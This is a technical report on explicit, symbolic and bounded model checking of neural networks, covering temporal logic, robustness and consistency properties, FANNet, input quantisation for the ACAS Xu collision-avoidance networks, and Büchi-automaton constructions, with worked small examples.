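# Explicit, symbolic and bounded model checking of deep neural networks

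## What model checking is and how a neural network becomes something to check

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a stated property. The user supplies a mathematical description of the system and a property written in logic, and a program called the model checker either confirms the property or returns a behaviour that violates it. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France published the founding papers independently in the early 1980s, and they received the 2007 Turing Award for this work. The method was first widely used in computer hardware. Intel had to recall a large number of Pentium processors because of a design bug, and researchers showed soon afterwards that formal verification could have found it (Clarke and Lerda, *Model Checking*, 2007). Many chip companies have used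 model checkers since.

Model checking suits a neural network less naturally than a chip, which moves from state to state as its clock ticks. A trained image classifier computes one output from one input and stops. Anyone who wants to model-check a network therefore has to decide first what its states are. Researchers have defined them in at least five ways, and the choice largely determines how many states there are and which properties make sense to check.

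### States, steps and temporal operators

A transition system consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and the steps allowed between them. It is a Kripke structure if each state is also labelled with the facts true in it. Clarke and Lerda write the states as a finite set S, the initial states as a subset I, the allowed steps as a relation R that contains the pair (s, t) whenever the system can step from s to t, and the labelling as L. They require every state to have a successor, so a run is an infinite sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … that starts in I and follows R. Their example is an alarm clock with four states: off, on, ringing and snoozed. The clock can step from ringing to snoozed but not from on to snoozed, because only a ringing alarm can be snoozed.

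Properties of runs need a language with some notion of time, and temporal logic provides one. Three operators do most of the work:

- G p, "always p": p holds now and in every later state of the run.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or in some later state.
- X p, "next p": p holds in the following state.

A fourth operator, p U q ("p until q"), means that q holds at some point and p holds in every state before then. A system satisfies such a formula when every run from every initial state satisfies it. The alarm clock satisfies G ¬(ring ∧ snooze) because it never rings while snoozed.

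Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, in their *Turing Lecture*, distinguish safety properties ("nothing bad happens", G ¬bad) from liveness properties ("something good happens", F goal). A finite run that ends in a bad state refutes G ¬bad. Refuting F goal requires an infinite run that never reaches the goal, which in a finite system is a path that enters a cycle and stays there. In both cases the model checker returns the run as a counterexample. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate the importance of this feature and observed that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples. When the system is a neural network, the counterexample is usually a concrete input for which the network violates the property.

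The main obstacle is state explosion. The number of states grows as the product of the sizes of all the variables' ranges. For example, n processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states, and an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states. Emerson estimated that plain enumeration can handle about a million states, or roughly 2²⁰, so it reaches its limit at about twenty binary inputs. A thousandfold increase in memory adds only about ten more bits. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, a number with 237 digits.

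Much of the research on model-checking algorithms has been an attempt to cope with this growth. The main families are these:

- Explicit model checking visits and stores the states one by one.
- Symbolic model checking, which some authors call "implicit", represents whole sets of states by formulas or by compressed decision graphs known as binary decision diagrams (BDDs).
- Bounded model checking gives a solver the question whether a violation exists within k steps.
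- On-the-fly model checking tests the property while building the state space, and so never builds the states it does not need.
- Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a property holds in a model with random steps, and its statistical variant estimates that probability from sampled runs.
- Hybrid model checking combines explicit and symbolic techniques in one procedure, which is a different matter from checking a "hybrid system", where continuous motion mixes with discrete switches.

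These categories overlap, so one tool can reasonably belong to two of them. A survey of the field, *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), treats explicit and implicit checking as the two main categories and the others as variations on them. Its overview table lists one BDD-based tool as bounded, while its text discusses the same tool under implicit model checking.

### What a feed-forward network computes

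In a feed-forward network data flow in one direction, from the input through a series of layers to the output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define the computation layer by layer. Write z⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input vector. Layer i multiplies the previous vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function σ to each entry:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾ z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

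The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities but preserves their order, so it does not change which class is picked.

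Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate their methods with a small network that has inputs x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden layer is z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its second is z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂), and its outputs are y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄. The input (1, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1, then z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, so y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9. For every input, z₃ and z₄ are at least zero, so y₁ is never negative and y₂ is never positive. This proves that the second class never scores higher than the first on any of infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. Verification tools search for such proofs in networks where nobody can spot them by eye.

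### Robustness, safety and consistency

Researchers cannot verify that a network is correct in general, for example that it recognises every stop sign, because nobody can write down a formula for "stop sign". They check narrower properties instead. Most of the work covers three classes of property, each of which can be written as a formula.

Robustness concerns one given input x₀. The network's decision must stay the same under every perturbation up to a stated size ε:

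for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

An input x that violates the formula is an adversarial example. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for a measure of distance, such as the largest change in any pixel or the number of input values that differ.

Safety in a single pass through the network means that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output. With A for the set of allowed inputs and B for the set of acceptable outputs, the formula is

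for all x: x ∈ A ⟹ f(x) ∈ B

When a network controls a system over time, safety means that no run of the controlled system reaches a forbidden state. This property is again written G ¬bad.

Consistency requires that any two similar inputs get similar outputs:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

For numerical outputs, the conclusion can instead be that f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′.

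The robustness and consistency formulas look nearly alike, but they differ in a way that considerably affects how much computation checking takes. In the robustness formula, x₀ is fixed, so one can run the network on it once to find its class c, then check whether every x in the ball around x₀ also gets class c. This is the safety formula with the ball as A and "class c wins" as B, so a single run of the network suffices as a counterexample. In the consistency formula, whether f(x) is acceptable depends on f(x′), and x′ varies too, so no fixed set B will work. Properties that relate several runs of a system are called hyperproperties.

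The standard remedy is to combine two copies of the network. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) call this self-composition in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. They duplicate every node and edge, feed x to one copy and x′ to the other, and treat the result as a single network that maps (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)). Consistency is then an ordinary safety property of the doubled network, where the allowed inputs are the pairs at most ε apart and the acceptable outputs are the pairs with the same class. *CertiFair* (2022) uses the same construction under the name "product network" to verify fairness, where x and x′ might describe two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex.

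Doubling the network squares the number of states and, for a method whose running time is exponential in the number of neurons, the worst-case running time. In 2017, verifiers could not handle the doubled networks. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), later work has shown that such checks are feasible, possibly because trained networks do not realise their full combinatorial potential in practice. This explanation of why the tools do better than the worst case is a conjecture, and it does not guarantee that they will do so on any particular network.

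Consistency has another difficulty, which better tools will not remove. If a classifier has continuous inputs and actually outputs two different classes, there is a boundary between them, and some pair of inputs on opposite sides of it will lie within ε of each other. The formula, taken literally, therefore fails for every such classifier. Athavale and colleagues instead require the two inputs to receive the same class only if the network's confidence in one of them, meaning the largest softmax probability, exceeds a threshold κ. A sensible network should have low confidence near a boundary, so pairs there no longer count as violations. Earlier work on fairness partitioned the inputs by categorical features and compared only pairs within the same part. Athavale and colleagues object that this does not allow continuous inputs alone to produce two classes, as they normally do in robustness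 problems.

Authors use these terms differently. In temporal logic, "safety" covers every property of the form "nothing bad happens". This includes robustness, so Athavale and colleagues classify local robustness as a safety property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang informally call a decision safe if it satisfies whatever property is in question. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) uses the input-output formula given above. The 2025 survey lists safety separately from robustness but also calls it "pointwise robustness", which blurs the distinction. "Consistency" also has several uses. The survey uses it to mean that similar inputs have similar outputs, Athavale and colleagues call much the same thing global robustness, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain local robustness in terms of "consistent predictions". In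 this report, robustness is a property at one given input, safety concerns forbidden outputs or states, and consistency compares two runs.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has three inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, each either −1 or +1. Its hidden neurons and its output are

h₁ = sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

h₂ = sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

h₃ = sign(x₁ − x₂ + x₃)

y = sign(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

The network's weights and activations are all −1 or +1, which makes it a binarised network. Each sum adds three odd numbers, so it is never zero and its sign is always defined. With eight possible inputs, the whole behaviour fits in a table.

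| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| + | − | − | − | + | + | + |
| − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| − | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| − | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| − | − | − | − | − | − | − |

The output equals x₁ in every row. Nothing in the weights makes this obvious, since all three inputs feed every hidden neuron.

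Three questions about this network can be put to any method:

1. Is the decision at (+,+,+) unchanged when any one input flips? This is robustness with ε equal to one flip. The answer is no, and the counterexample is (−,+,+), where the output is −.
2. Is the decision at (+,+,+) unchanged when only x₂ and x₃ may change? This is robustness against a restricted set of perturbations. The answer is yes, and the first four rows prove it.
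3. Do any two inputs that agree on x₁ get the same output? This is consistency, with "similar" meaning "equal in x₁". The answer is yes.

The third question has the form of a fairness property, with x₁ as the relevant qualification and x₂ and x₃ as attributes that should make no difference. A brute-force checker has to consider 64 pairs of inputs instead of 8 single inputs. Defining "similar" as "at most one flip apart" would have been a poor choice because it recreates the boundary problem on a small scale. A series of single flips can turn any input into any other, so only a network with constant output could pass.

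### Five ways to give a network states

The simplest approach is to treat the possible inputs, or the possible disturbances of one input, as states. For the first question above, the model starts in the state (+,+,+) and can step to any of the four inputs that differ from it in at most one place. Each state is labelled with its output, and the model checker checks G (y = +). The formula fails because the model can step to (−,+,+), where y is not +. Naseer and colleagues describe their earlier tool FANNet this way, with one initial state and one further state for each combination of noise pattern and output class. A time step in such a model represents the choice of a disturbance, and nothing relevant happens after that choice.

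A second approach treats the layers as moments in time. *Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines a temporal logic on this basis, called ReLU Temporal Logic (ReTL). Its basic formulas compare vectors of real numbers using <, ≤, = and the like, whereas ordinary temporal logic starts from facts that are true or false in a state. The terms being compared are built from constant vectors and vector variables by adding two terms, multiplying a term by a constant matrix, or picking out the i-th entry t[i]. A term can also have the form ○ᵏt, which is the value that t becomes k layers later. A single ○ stands for ReLU(Mt + b), where M and b are the weights and biases of the layer in question, except that the last layer has no ReLU. Formulas can also contain "and", "or" and "not", the temporal operators X and U (from which F and G can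 be defined), and the quantifiers "for all x ∈ ℝⁿ" and "there is an x ∈ ℝⁿ".

For a network with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs, robustness of the first class at a point x becomes

∀y ∈ ℝ². (‖x − y‖∞ < ε → ○²y[2] ≤ ○²y[1])

In words, if both coordinates of y lie within ε of those of x, then the second output on y is no larger than the first. Liu and colleagues joined this formula with "or" to the corresponding formula for the other class, and checked the result on a network with five hidden neurons and integer weights. At the origin, their tool found counterexamples for ε = 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and confirmed robustness for 0.01 and 0.001.

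This result can be checked by hand from the published weights. Near the origin, two of the five hidden neurons output zero and the other three are positive, so the network is linear there and its first output exceeds its second by 2 − 90y₁ + 3y₂. The smallest value of this difference in a square of half-width ε around the origin is 2 − 93ε. It turns negative at about ε = 0.0215, which is between 0.01 and 0.025, consistent with the result.

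The algorithm does the same thing systematically. It picks a subset of the hidden neurons and treats exactly these as active. Each ReLU is then either the identity or zero, so the formula reduces to linear equations and inequalities, including inequalities that require the chosen neurons to be active and the rest inactive. It then moves on to the next subset. With n hidden neurons, there can be 2ⁿ subsets.

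Quantifiers make model checking harder. Unrestricted ReTL contains the first-order theory of the real numbers, whose decision problem is doubly exponential. Liu and colleagues therefore consider only formulas with at most two alternating blocks of quantifiers, the fragment Σ₂ ∪ Π₂, and prove that model checking for this fragment is in EXPSPACE, meaning that the memory needed is at most exponential in the number of hidden neurons. With a single block, which is enough to express robustness, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

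The largest experiment used two blocks, with the formula "for every x in the unit square there is a c such that the first output is at most c". The check took 1 second with three hidden neurons, 353 seconds with six and 1,547 seconds with seven, and with eight it exceeded the one-hour limit. The formula is true of every ReLU network, because a continuous function on a closed square has a maximum. The experiment therefore provides information only about running time, and the results are discouraging.

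The temporal part of ReTL may add little for feed-forward networks. Such a network has a fixed number of layers, so "until" unfolds into a finite combination of "next", as Liu and colleagues point out. They kept "until" partly with recurrent networks in mind. The expressive power comes from the quantifiers. With two vector variables, ReTL can state consistency directly, by comparing ○²x with ○²y for all x and y close to each other. Checking this still involves a second copy of the network, which appears when the algorithm writes out what the two ○ terms stand for.

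The third approach treats the network as a program. A program already has states, each consisting of the current line of code and the contents of memory. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write networks in C and express properties as assertions that must hold whenever the program reaches them. This approach is more precise than most verification work, which treats weights and activations as real numbers. Computers round after every operation, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. Manino and colleagues cite evidence that these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that real-valued tools produce.

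Their example is the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1). It never decreases over the real numbers, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic, where it maps 15 to 0.9375 and a number about three millionths larger to 0.93749994. The C program that exposes this takes two arbitrary numbers x₁ ≤ x₂ and asserts that softsign(x₂) ≥ softsign(x₁). The assertion implements the two-copy construction in one line by calling the function twice.

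Verification at this level of precision takes a lot of computation. Manino and colleagues ran eight leading software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 such programs. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect verdicts on 3%. Dedicated neural network verifiers, which are built to analyse one pass through a network and mostly use real arithmetic, can check robustness on networks with more than a million neurons. Whether the states represent noise, layers or program lines, every run of a feed-forward network ends after a known number of steps, and the property being checked concerns a single pass. There is therefore little reason to prefer a general model checker for checking the robustness of a large network in real arithmetic. The reason to use one must be something that the dedicated tools do not handle, such as exact machine arithmetic or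 behaviour over time.

A network produces behaviour over time when it runs in a closed loop with an environment. It reads the environment's state, its output changes that state, and the cycle repeats. The states of the transition system are now the states of the environment, together with the network's memory if it has any. Runs have no fixed end, and "always" and "eventually" regain their usual meaning. If the environment can respond to the same action in several ways, the runs branch. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti verify such systems, including those whose agents have memory, against linear temporal logic formulas with and without a time limit.

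The example network becomes a closed loop if one feeds it back on itself. At each step the new x₁ is the output y, the new x₂ is the old x₁, and the new x₃ is the old x₂. A state is bad when x₃ = −1. The eight states have these successors:

| State | Next state | Bad? |
|---|---|---|
| (+,+,+) | (+,+,+) | no |
| (+,+,−) | (+,+,+) | yes |
| (+,−,+) | (+,+,−) | no |
| (+,−,−) | (+,+,−) | yes |
| (−,+,+) | (−,−,+) | no |
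| (−,+,−) | (−,−,+) | yes |
| (−,−,+) | (−,−,−) | no |
| (−,−,−) | (−,−,−) | yes |

Whether G ¬bad holds depends on where the loop starts. From (+,+,+), the loop stays in the same state and never reaches the bad one. From (−,+,+), it passes through (−,−,+), which is still good, and reaches the bad state (−,−,−) after two steps, so a check limited to one step would miss the violation.

A recurrent network already has steps, because it reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. If the items are letters, the input is a word, the hidden vectors are the states, and each letter causes a step. If the network classifies words as accepted or rejected, the accepted words form a language, and a safety property can take the form "every word the network accepts belongs to a given set of permitted words". Because the hidden vector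 consists of real numbers, the mathematical model may have infinitely many states. Several groups therefore learn a finite automaton from the network's outputs and check the automaton instead. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) treats generated text in a similar way. The state is the text a transformer has produced so far, and each new token, a word or piece of a word, is a random step.

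## Explicit model checking: visiting the states one by one

Explicit model checking is the most literal way to check every behaviour of a system. The program begins with the initial states, computes which states can follow them, then which can follow those, and remembers every state it has met. To check G ¬bad, it needs a successor function, which returns the states one step away from a given state, and a test for bad states. It then works as follows:

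1. Put every initial state into a queue and into a table of visited states.
2. If the queue is empty, stop and report that the property holds.
3. Otherwise take the first state out of the queue. If it is bad, stop and report the run that led to it.
4. Compute the successors of this state. Add each one that is not yet in the table to both the table and the queue, with a note of the state it came from.
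5. Return to step 2.

The program uses the notes made in step 4 to trace a bad state back to the start, and this path is the counterexample. Because the queue releases states in order of their distance from the start, no shorter counterexample exists. The table keeps the program from exploring the same state twice, which also lets it prove properties of endless runs. When the example loop starts at (+,+,+), the only successor is (+,+,+) itself, which is already in the table. The queue is then empty, and the program has proved after one state that the loop never reaches a bad state. When the loop starts at (−,+,+), the program takes (−,+,+), then (−,−,+), then (−,−,−) from the queue and reports these three states as the counterexample.

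Each reachable state enters the queue once, so the running time is proportional to the number of reachable states plus the number of steps between them. Memory use is proportional to the number of states, and memory usually runs out first. If each state consists of eight 32-bit numbers, a billion states take up 32 gigabytes before any overhead. Tools such as DIVINE search C programs this way, with the contents of the program's memory as the state.

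The procedure is much simpler for a single pass through a feed-forward network. The first question about the example network is whether the decision at (+,+,+) survives any one flip. Four inputs lie within one flip of (+,+,+), counting (+,+,+) itself, and the checker runs the network on each until it gets the output −. It gets this output at the counterexample (−,+,+), after two runs if it flips x₁ first and four if it flips x₁ last. The second question, where only x₂ and x₃ may change, also involves four inputs, and the checker has to run the network on all of them because the answer is yes.

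For both questions, the checker can discard each output after checking it, so it needs no table and is limited only by time. The third question, consistency, is a partial exception. It concerns 64 pairs of inputs, but the checker can run the network eight times, store the eight outputs, and compare those that share a value of x₁. An explicit checker with enough memory for the outputs therefore doesn't need a second copy of the network. It still runs the network once per input, and only the number of comparisons grows.

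### Temporal properties and automata

The procedure above works for properties that a single bad state can refute. A more general version uses automata, and *Model checking deep neural networks* treats it as the standard form of explicit model checking. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a Büchi automaton as a finite set of states with an initial state, labelled transitions and some final states. The automaton accepts an infinite word if some run on that word passes through a final state infinitely often.

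The model checker first builds a Büchi automaton for the negation of the property, which accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. It then forms the product of this automaton with the system. Each state of the product pairs a system state with an automaton state, and the two change together. If the product accepts no runs, the system satisfies the property. Otherwise, any accepted run is a counterexample.

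Suppose the example loop should always eventually return to a good state, written G F (x₃ = +). A run violates this property if x₃ eventually stays at − forever. An automaton with two states, p and q, recognises these runs. It starts in p and can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a state with x₃ = −, it can also move to q. Once in q, it can read only states with x₃ = −, and q is final. If the loop starts at (−,+,+), the automaton stays in p for two readings, moves to q at (−,−,−), and remains in q because the loop remains at (−,−,−). The counterexample is therefore a path of two steps followed by a cycle of length one. If the loop starts at (+,+,+), the automaton can never leave p, so the product accepts no runs and the property holds.

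To check whether the product is empty, the model checker looks for a reachable final state that lies on a cycle. According to Bollig, this takes time linear in the number of states and transitions. The product has at most as many states as the number in the system times the number in the automaton. The automaton is small for a short formula, so the time usually depends mostly on the size of the system.

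Few researchers have applied the full procedure to neural networks. The 2025 survey describes a 2020 attempt by Wang and colleagues, who wrote a model as a program and checked a temporal formula about its prediction errors over successive attack iterations. Their example was a linear fit to generated data, so it is weak evidence about deep networks, and the survey found no evaluation of performance. Most other work checks a property of a single pass, for which the simple search is enough.

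### FANNet: noise patterns as states

In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) applied model checking to a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia. The network has one hidden layer of 20 neurons and uses the activity of five genes, which they selected from 7,129 genetic attributes. They took a patient record that the network classified correctly, allowed each input to vary by up to a set percentage of its value, and used a model checker to search for a variation that changed the diagnosis. If one existed, they reduced the percentage and tried again. The largest range without a counterexample is the network's noise tolerance.

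For every correctly classified record in the test set, the tolerance was at least 11% in either direction. Some records withstood 50% noise, while others, presumably close to the boundary between the classes, tolerated much less. The result holds only for noise in whole percentages, so it does not cover a disturbance of 3.5%. The cases could be listed only because the set of noise values was finite.

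Naseer and colleagues also used the counterexamples to study the network. About 70% of the training records belonged to one class, and records of the other class were more likely to be misclassified under noise, which is consistent with a training bias. They found no counterexample with positive noise on one input, but a larger collection they later gathered with the successor tool FANNet+ contained some. Unless the search is exhaustive, the absence of a kind of counterexample from the list doesn't prove that none exists. To find out, one would have to check the property directly with that input's noise restricted to positive values.

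FANNet's model has an initial state and a separate state for each pair of noise pattern and output class, so n patterns and C classes give 1 + nC states. The model can move from any state to any of the nC noisy ones, which gives nC(nC + 1) transitions. In the 2023 paper, Naseer and colleagues calculated these numbers for a second network, which predicts heart disease and has three hidden layers, 622 parameters and two output classes. They applied noise to four inputs. Noise of up to 1% can take three values per input, −1, 0 and +1, so there are 3⁴ patterns.

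| Noise range | Patterns | States | Transitions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 3⁴ = 81 | 163 | 26,406 | about 430 s |
| ±2% | 5⁴ = 625 | 1,251 | 1,563,750 | about 13,770 s |
| ±10% | 21⁴ = 194,481 | 388,963 | about 1.5 × 10¹¹ | about 87,800 s |

These formulas count more states and transitions than necessary. The network is deterministic, so each noise pattern leads to one class, and at most n of the nC noisy states are reachable. The transitions between noisy states are also redundant, because any state reached by choosing a second noise pattern could have been reached by the first choice. An explicit search of the last case would need 194,481 runs of the network. With 622 parameters, that is roughly 120 million multiplications, which would take an ordinary processor about a second, whereas FANNet took about 24 hours.

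In 2023 Naseer and colleagues described FANNet as both "SAT-based" and "explicit state" model checking, which sounds contradictory. In the original paper, the model was explicit in that it listed the noise patterns as separate states, but the engine was nuXmv, which Naseer and colleagues call an "SMT-based symbolic model checker". They chose nuXmv because solver-based tools can handle more variables than tools based on BDDs. FANNet+ also runs on nuXmv, so both used a symbolic engine.

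The timings fit this reading. From the first row of the table to the second, the number of states grows about eightfold and the time 32-fold, but from the second to the third, the states grow 311-fold and the time only about sixfold. The running time of a program that visited the states one by one would not grow like this. The 24 hours therefore reflect how nuXmv handled an awkward model, and are very weak evidence of how long explicit search takes.

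In the same 2023 paper, Naseer and colleagues made a comparison closer to explicit search, between FANNet and a MATLAB script that tried every noise combination on the leukaemia network. They present the script as testing, but it amounts to a proof because it covers every allowed case. FANNet took significantly longer, although its time and memory use grew more slowly as the noise range widened. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the strength of model checking is more prominent for larger networks, which may be right but is an extrapolation from a very small one.

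### Rounding the inputs: the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test of how far running the network on every input can go beyond small cases is ACAS Xu, a version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best action for each situation in advance and stored the scores in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for practical flight hardware. Julian and colleagues compressed the table into 45 neural networks that occupy 2.4 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle towards it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

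The networks have six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters each. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published a set of safety properties for them, which have become a standard benchmark for neural network verifiers. One property, φ₉, requires the network to advise "strong left" when an intruder is nearby in a certain position, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". The properties can be hard for tools that analyse the network's internal computations. A 2020 verifier was the first to settle properties φ₁ to φ₄ within ten minutes per case, but needed 1.7 hours for φ₇.

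Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid this analysis by putting a rounding layer in front of the network, which replaces each input with the nearest value on a fixed grid. If f is the original network and q the rounding function, the new network is f(q(x)). It accepts infinitely many inputs, but f only receives grid points, so one can run f on all of them. The grid uses the values in the lookup table: 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four speeds for each of the two aircraft, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points.

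The original training data were not available for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated tables with a related open-source system and trained two networks. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and the large one has seven hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They compared their method with the verifier ReluVal on φ₉, whose input range contains 60 grid points.

| Method | Small network | Large network |
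|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, several cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, 60 points, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Once the outputs for the whole grid are available, a checker can test any number of properties against them. The large network has nearly six times as many parameters as the small one. For the whole grid, enumeration took a little over twice as long on the large network, whereas ReluVal took 275 times as long.

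The 60-point check is slightly incomplete. By Jia and Rinard's definition, the checker must include every grid point to which an allowed input rounds, and some of these lie just outside the property's range. For example, φ₉ allows angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians. The grid points nearest to the lower end are −0.471 and −0.314, and −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is not among the 60 points. Checking the full grid would include it and takes less than a second.

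The time enumeration takes is the number of grid points multiplied by the time for one run of the network. The size of the network affects only the time per run, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The architecture hardly matters, since the checker only has to be able to run the network. The number of grid points is found by multiplying together the numbers of levels of all the inputs. Five inputs with 100 levels each give 10¹⁰ points, which would take about 75 minutes at the speed Jia and Rinard measured for the small network on their machine. A sixth such input would raise the time to five days, and a seventh to well over a year. Black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels have only two levels per pixel, but there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, too many to enumerate at any speed.

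The feasibility of explicit checking depends on the number of inputs that the property allows, which can be much smaller than the number of all possible inputs. To check whether the decision on one such image stays the same when up to three pixels are flipped, the checker must visit about 80 million images, which is feasible for a small network. With up to four flips, there are 15.7 billion. Explicit checking can therefore establish robustness on images, but only against very small disturbances.

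Rounding alone does not make verification easy. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) consider networks that compute entirely in fixed precision, so inputs and intermediate results have only finitely many possible values. They prove that deciding whether an allowed input leads to an output that satisfies given linear constraints is still NP-complete, as it is for exact rational arithmetic, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. This is consistent with Jia and Rinard's result, because the hardness proof relies on networks whose number of inputs can grow, while the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs.

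The guarantee covers the rounded network f(q(x)) and not the original f. A network with one input shows the difference:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

The output of f is 0 at every whole number, but 0.1 at x = 0.5. If q rounds to whole numbers, the property "the output is 0" holds for f(q(x)) at every input but fails for f. The proof therefore applies to the aircraft's network only if the rounding layer is installed there too. Without that layer, the check only tests selected points. Naseer and colleagues ran such a test on ACAS Xu networks, using regularly spaced inputs and no rounding layer, and warn that it can miss rare violations.

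In return, the proof for the rounded network is exact. The checker can run the same code on the same hardware as the aircraft, so the result includes every rounding error of the machine arithmetic. Verifiers that treat the computation as real-valued cannot account for these errors exactly.

The effect of rounding on accuracy is harder to determine. Jia and Rinard report that the small network recommends the same action as the table at 96.87% of the table's entries and the large network at 98.54%. These figures would be the same without the rounding layer, because every entry is a grid point, which the layer leaves unchanged. Any loss of accuracy occurs between grid points, where the system now treats a speed of 126 as 150, for example. To support rounding there, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which looking up the nearest table entry gave effective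 advice. Those simulations are reasonable evidence for this application, but another application would need its own. The rounding layer adds about 2% to the running time.

Property φ₉ concerns a single advisory, so proving it does not show that a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart. That depends on how the aircraft move in response. A later method, quantised state backreachability, extends the rounding idea to the whole closed loop.

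### A Büchi automaton for a whole network

Enumeration needs a finite set of inputs. *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) gives an explicit construction that covers all real inputs without rounding. It turns the network into a Büchi automaton that reads numbers digit by digit. Each state stores the information needed from the digits read so far, rather than representing a whole input.

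An infinite word encodes a real number as a sign, the binary digits before the point, the point, and the digits after it. Parallel tracks hold several numbers with their points aligned, as in written addition, and the automaton reads one column at a time. A network with m inputs and n outputs needs m + n tracks. The automaton accepts the word exactly when the output tracks hold the numbers that the network computes from those on the input tracks.

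The construction starts from small automata for single operations. To check that one number is the sum of two others, an automaton only has to keep track of the carry. It reads the most significant digits first, so it guesses the carry that will come from the right and verifies the guess in the next column. Multiplication by a fixed weight also involves carries of limited size, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the weight. ReLU requires a comparison with zero. Some numbers have two representations, such as 1100.000… and 1011.111… for twelve, so a further automaton recognises when two words stand for the same number.

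Sälzer and colleagues then assemble the network from these parts:

1. For each neuron, they add tracks for the weighted inputs, the bias and the sum, intersect the automata that check each of these, and delete the extra tracks.
2. For each layer, they intersect the automata of its neurons.
3. For the network, they connect the output tracks of each layer to the input tracks of the next, and delete the tracks in between.

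Each intersection multiplies the numbers of states, so the number of states in the final automaton can be exponential in the size of the network, measured by the digits needed to write down all its weights and biases. This growth is unavoidable unless P = NP, because the automaton can be used to solve an NP-complete problem. The automaton therefore handles infinitely many input values but only small networks, whereas Jia and Rinard's enumeration can handle large networks with few input values.

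The automata belong to a restricted class in which an accepting run switches once from non-final to final states and never returns. This makes several operations easier than for general Büchi automata, and the emptiness check takes linear time. To verify robustness, one intersects the network's automaton with a second automaton that accepts the inputs near x₀ and a third that accepts outputs for which the desired class does not have the highest score. If the intersection is empty, the network is robust at x₀; otherwise, any accepted word encodes an adversarial example.

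In the example network, every value is a single sign, so each word can be one column with four entries, (x₁, x₂, x₃, y), and the automaton accepts the eight columns that match the rows of the network's table. Deleting the tracks for x₂ and x₃ leaves two different columns, (+,+) and (−,−). This proves consistency, because each value of x₁ occurs with only one output, and also shows that y = x₁. An automaton that represents the whole behaviour of a network can therefore be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when building it. Sälzer and colleagues suggest using such automata to compare two networks.

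The digit-by-digit method suits fixed-point numbers because their radix points are always aligned. Floating-point numbers are less convenient. Two numbers with different exponents have to be aligned before they can be added, so the automaton would have to remember digits it has read but cannot use yet.

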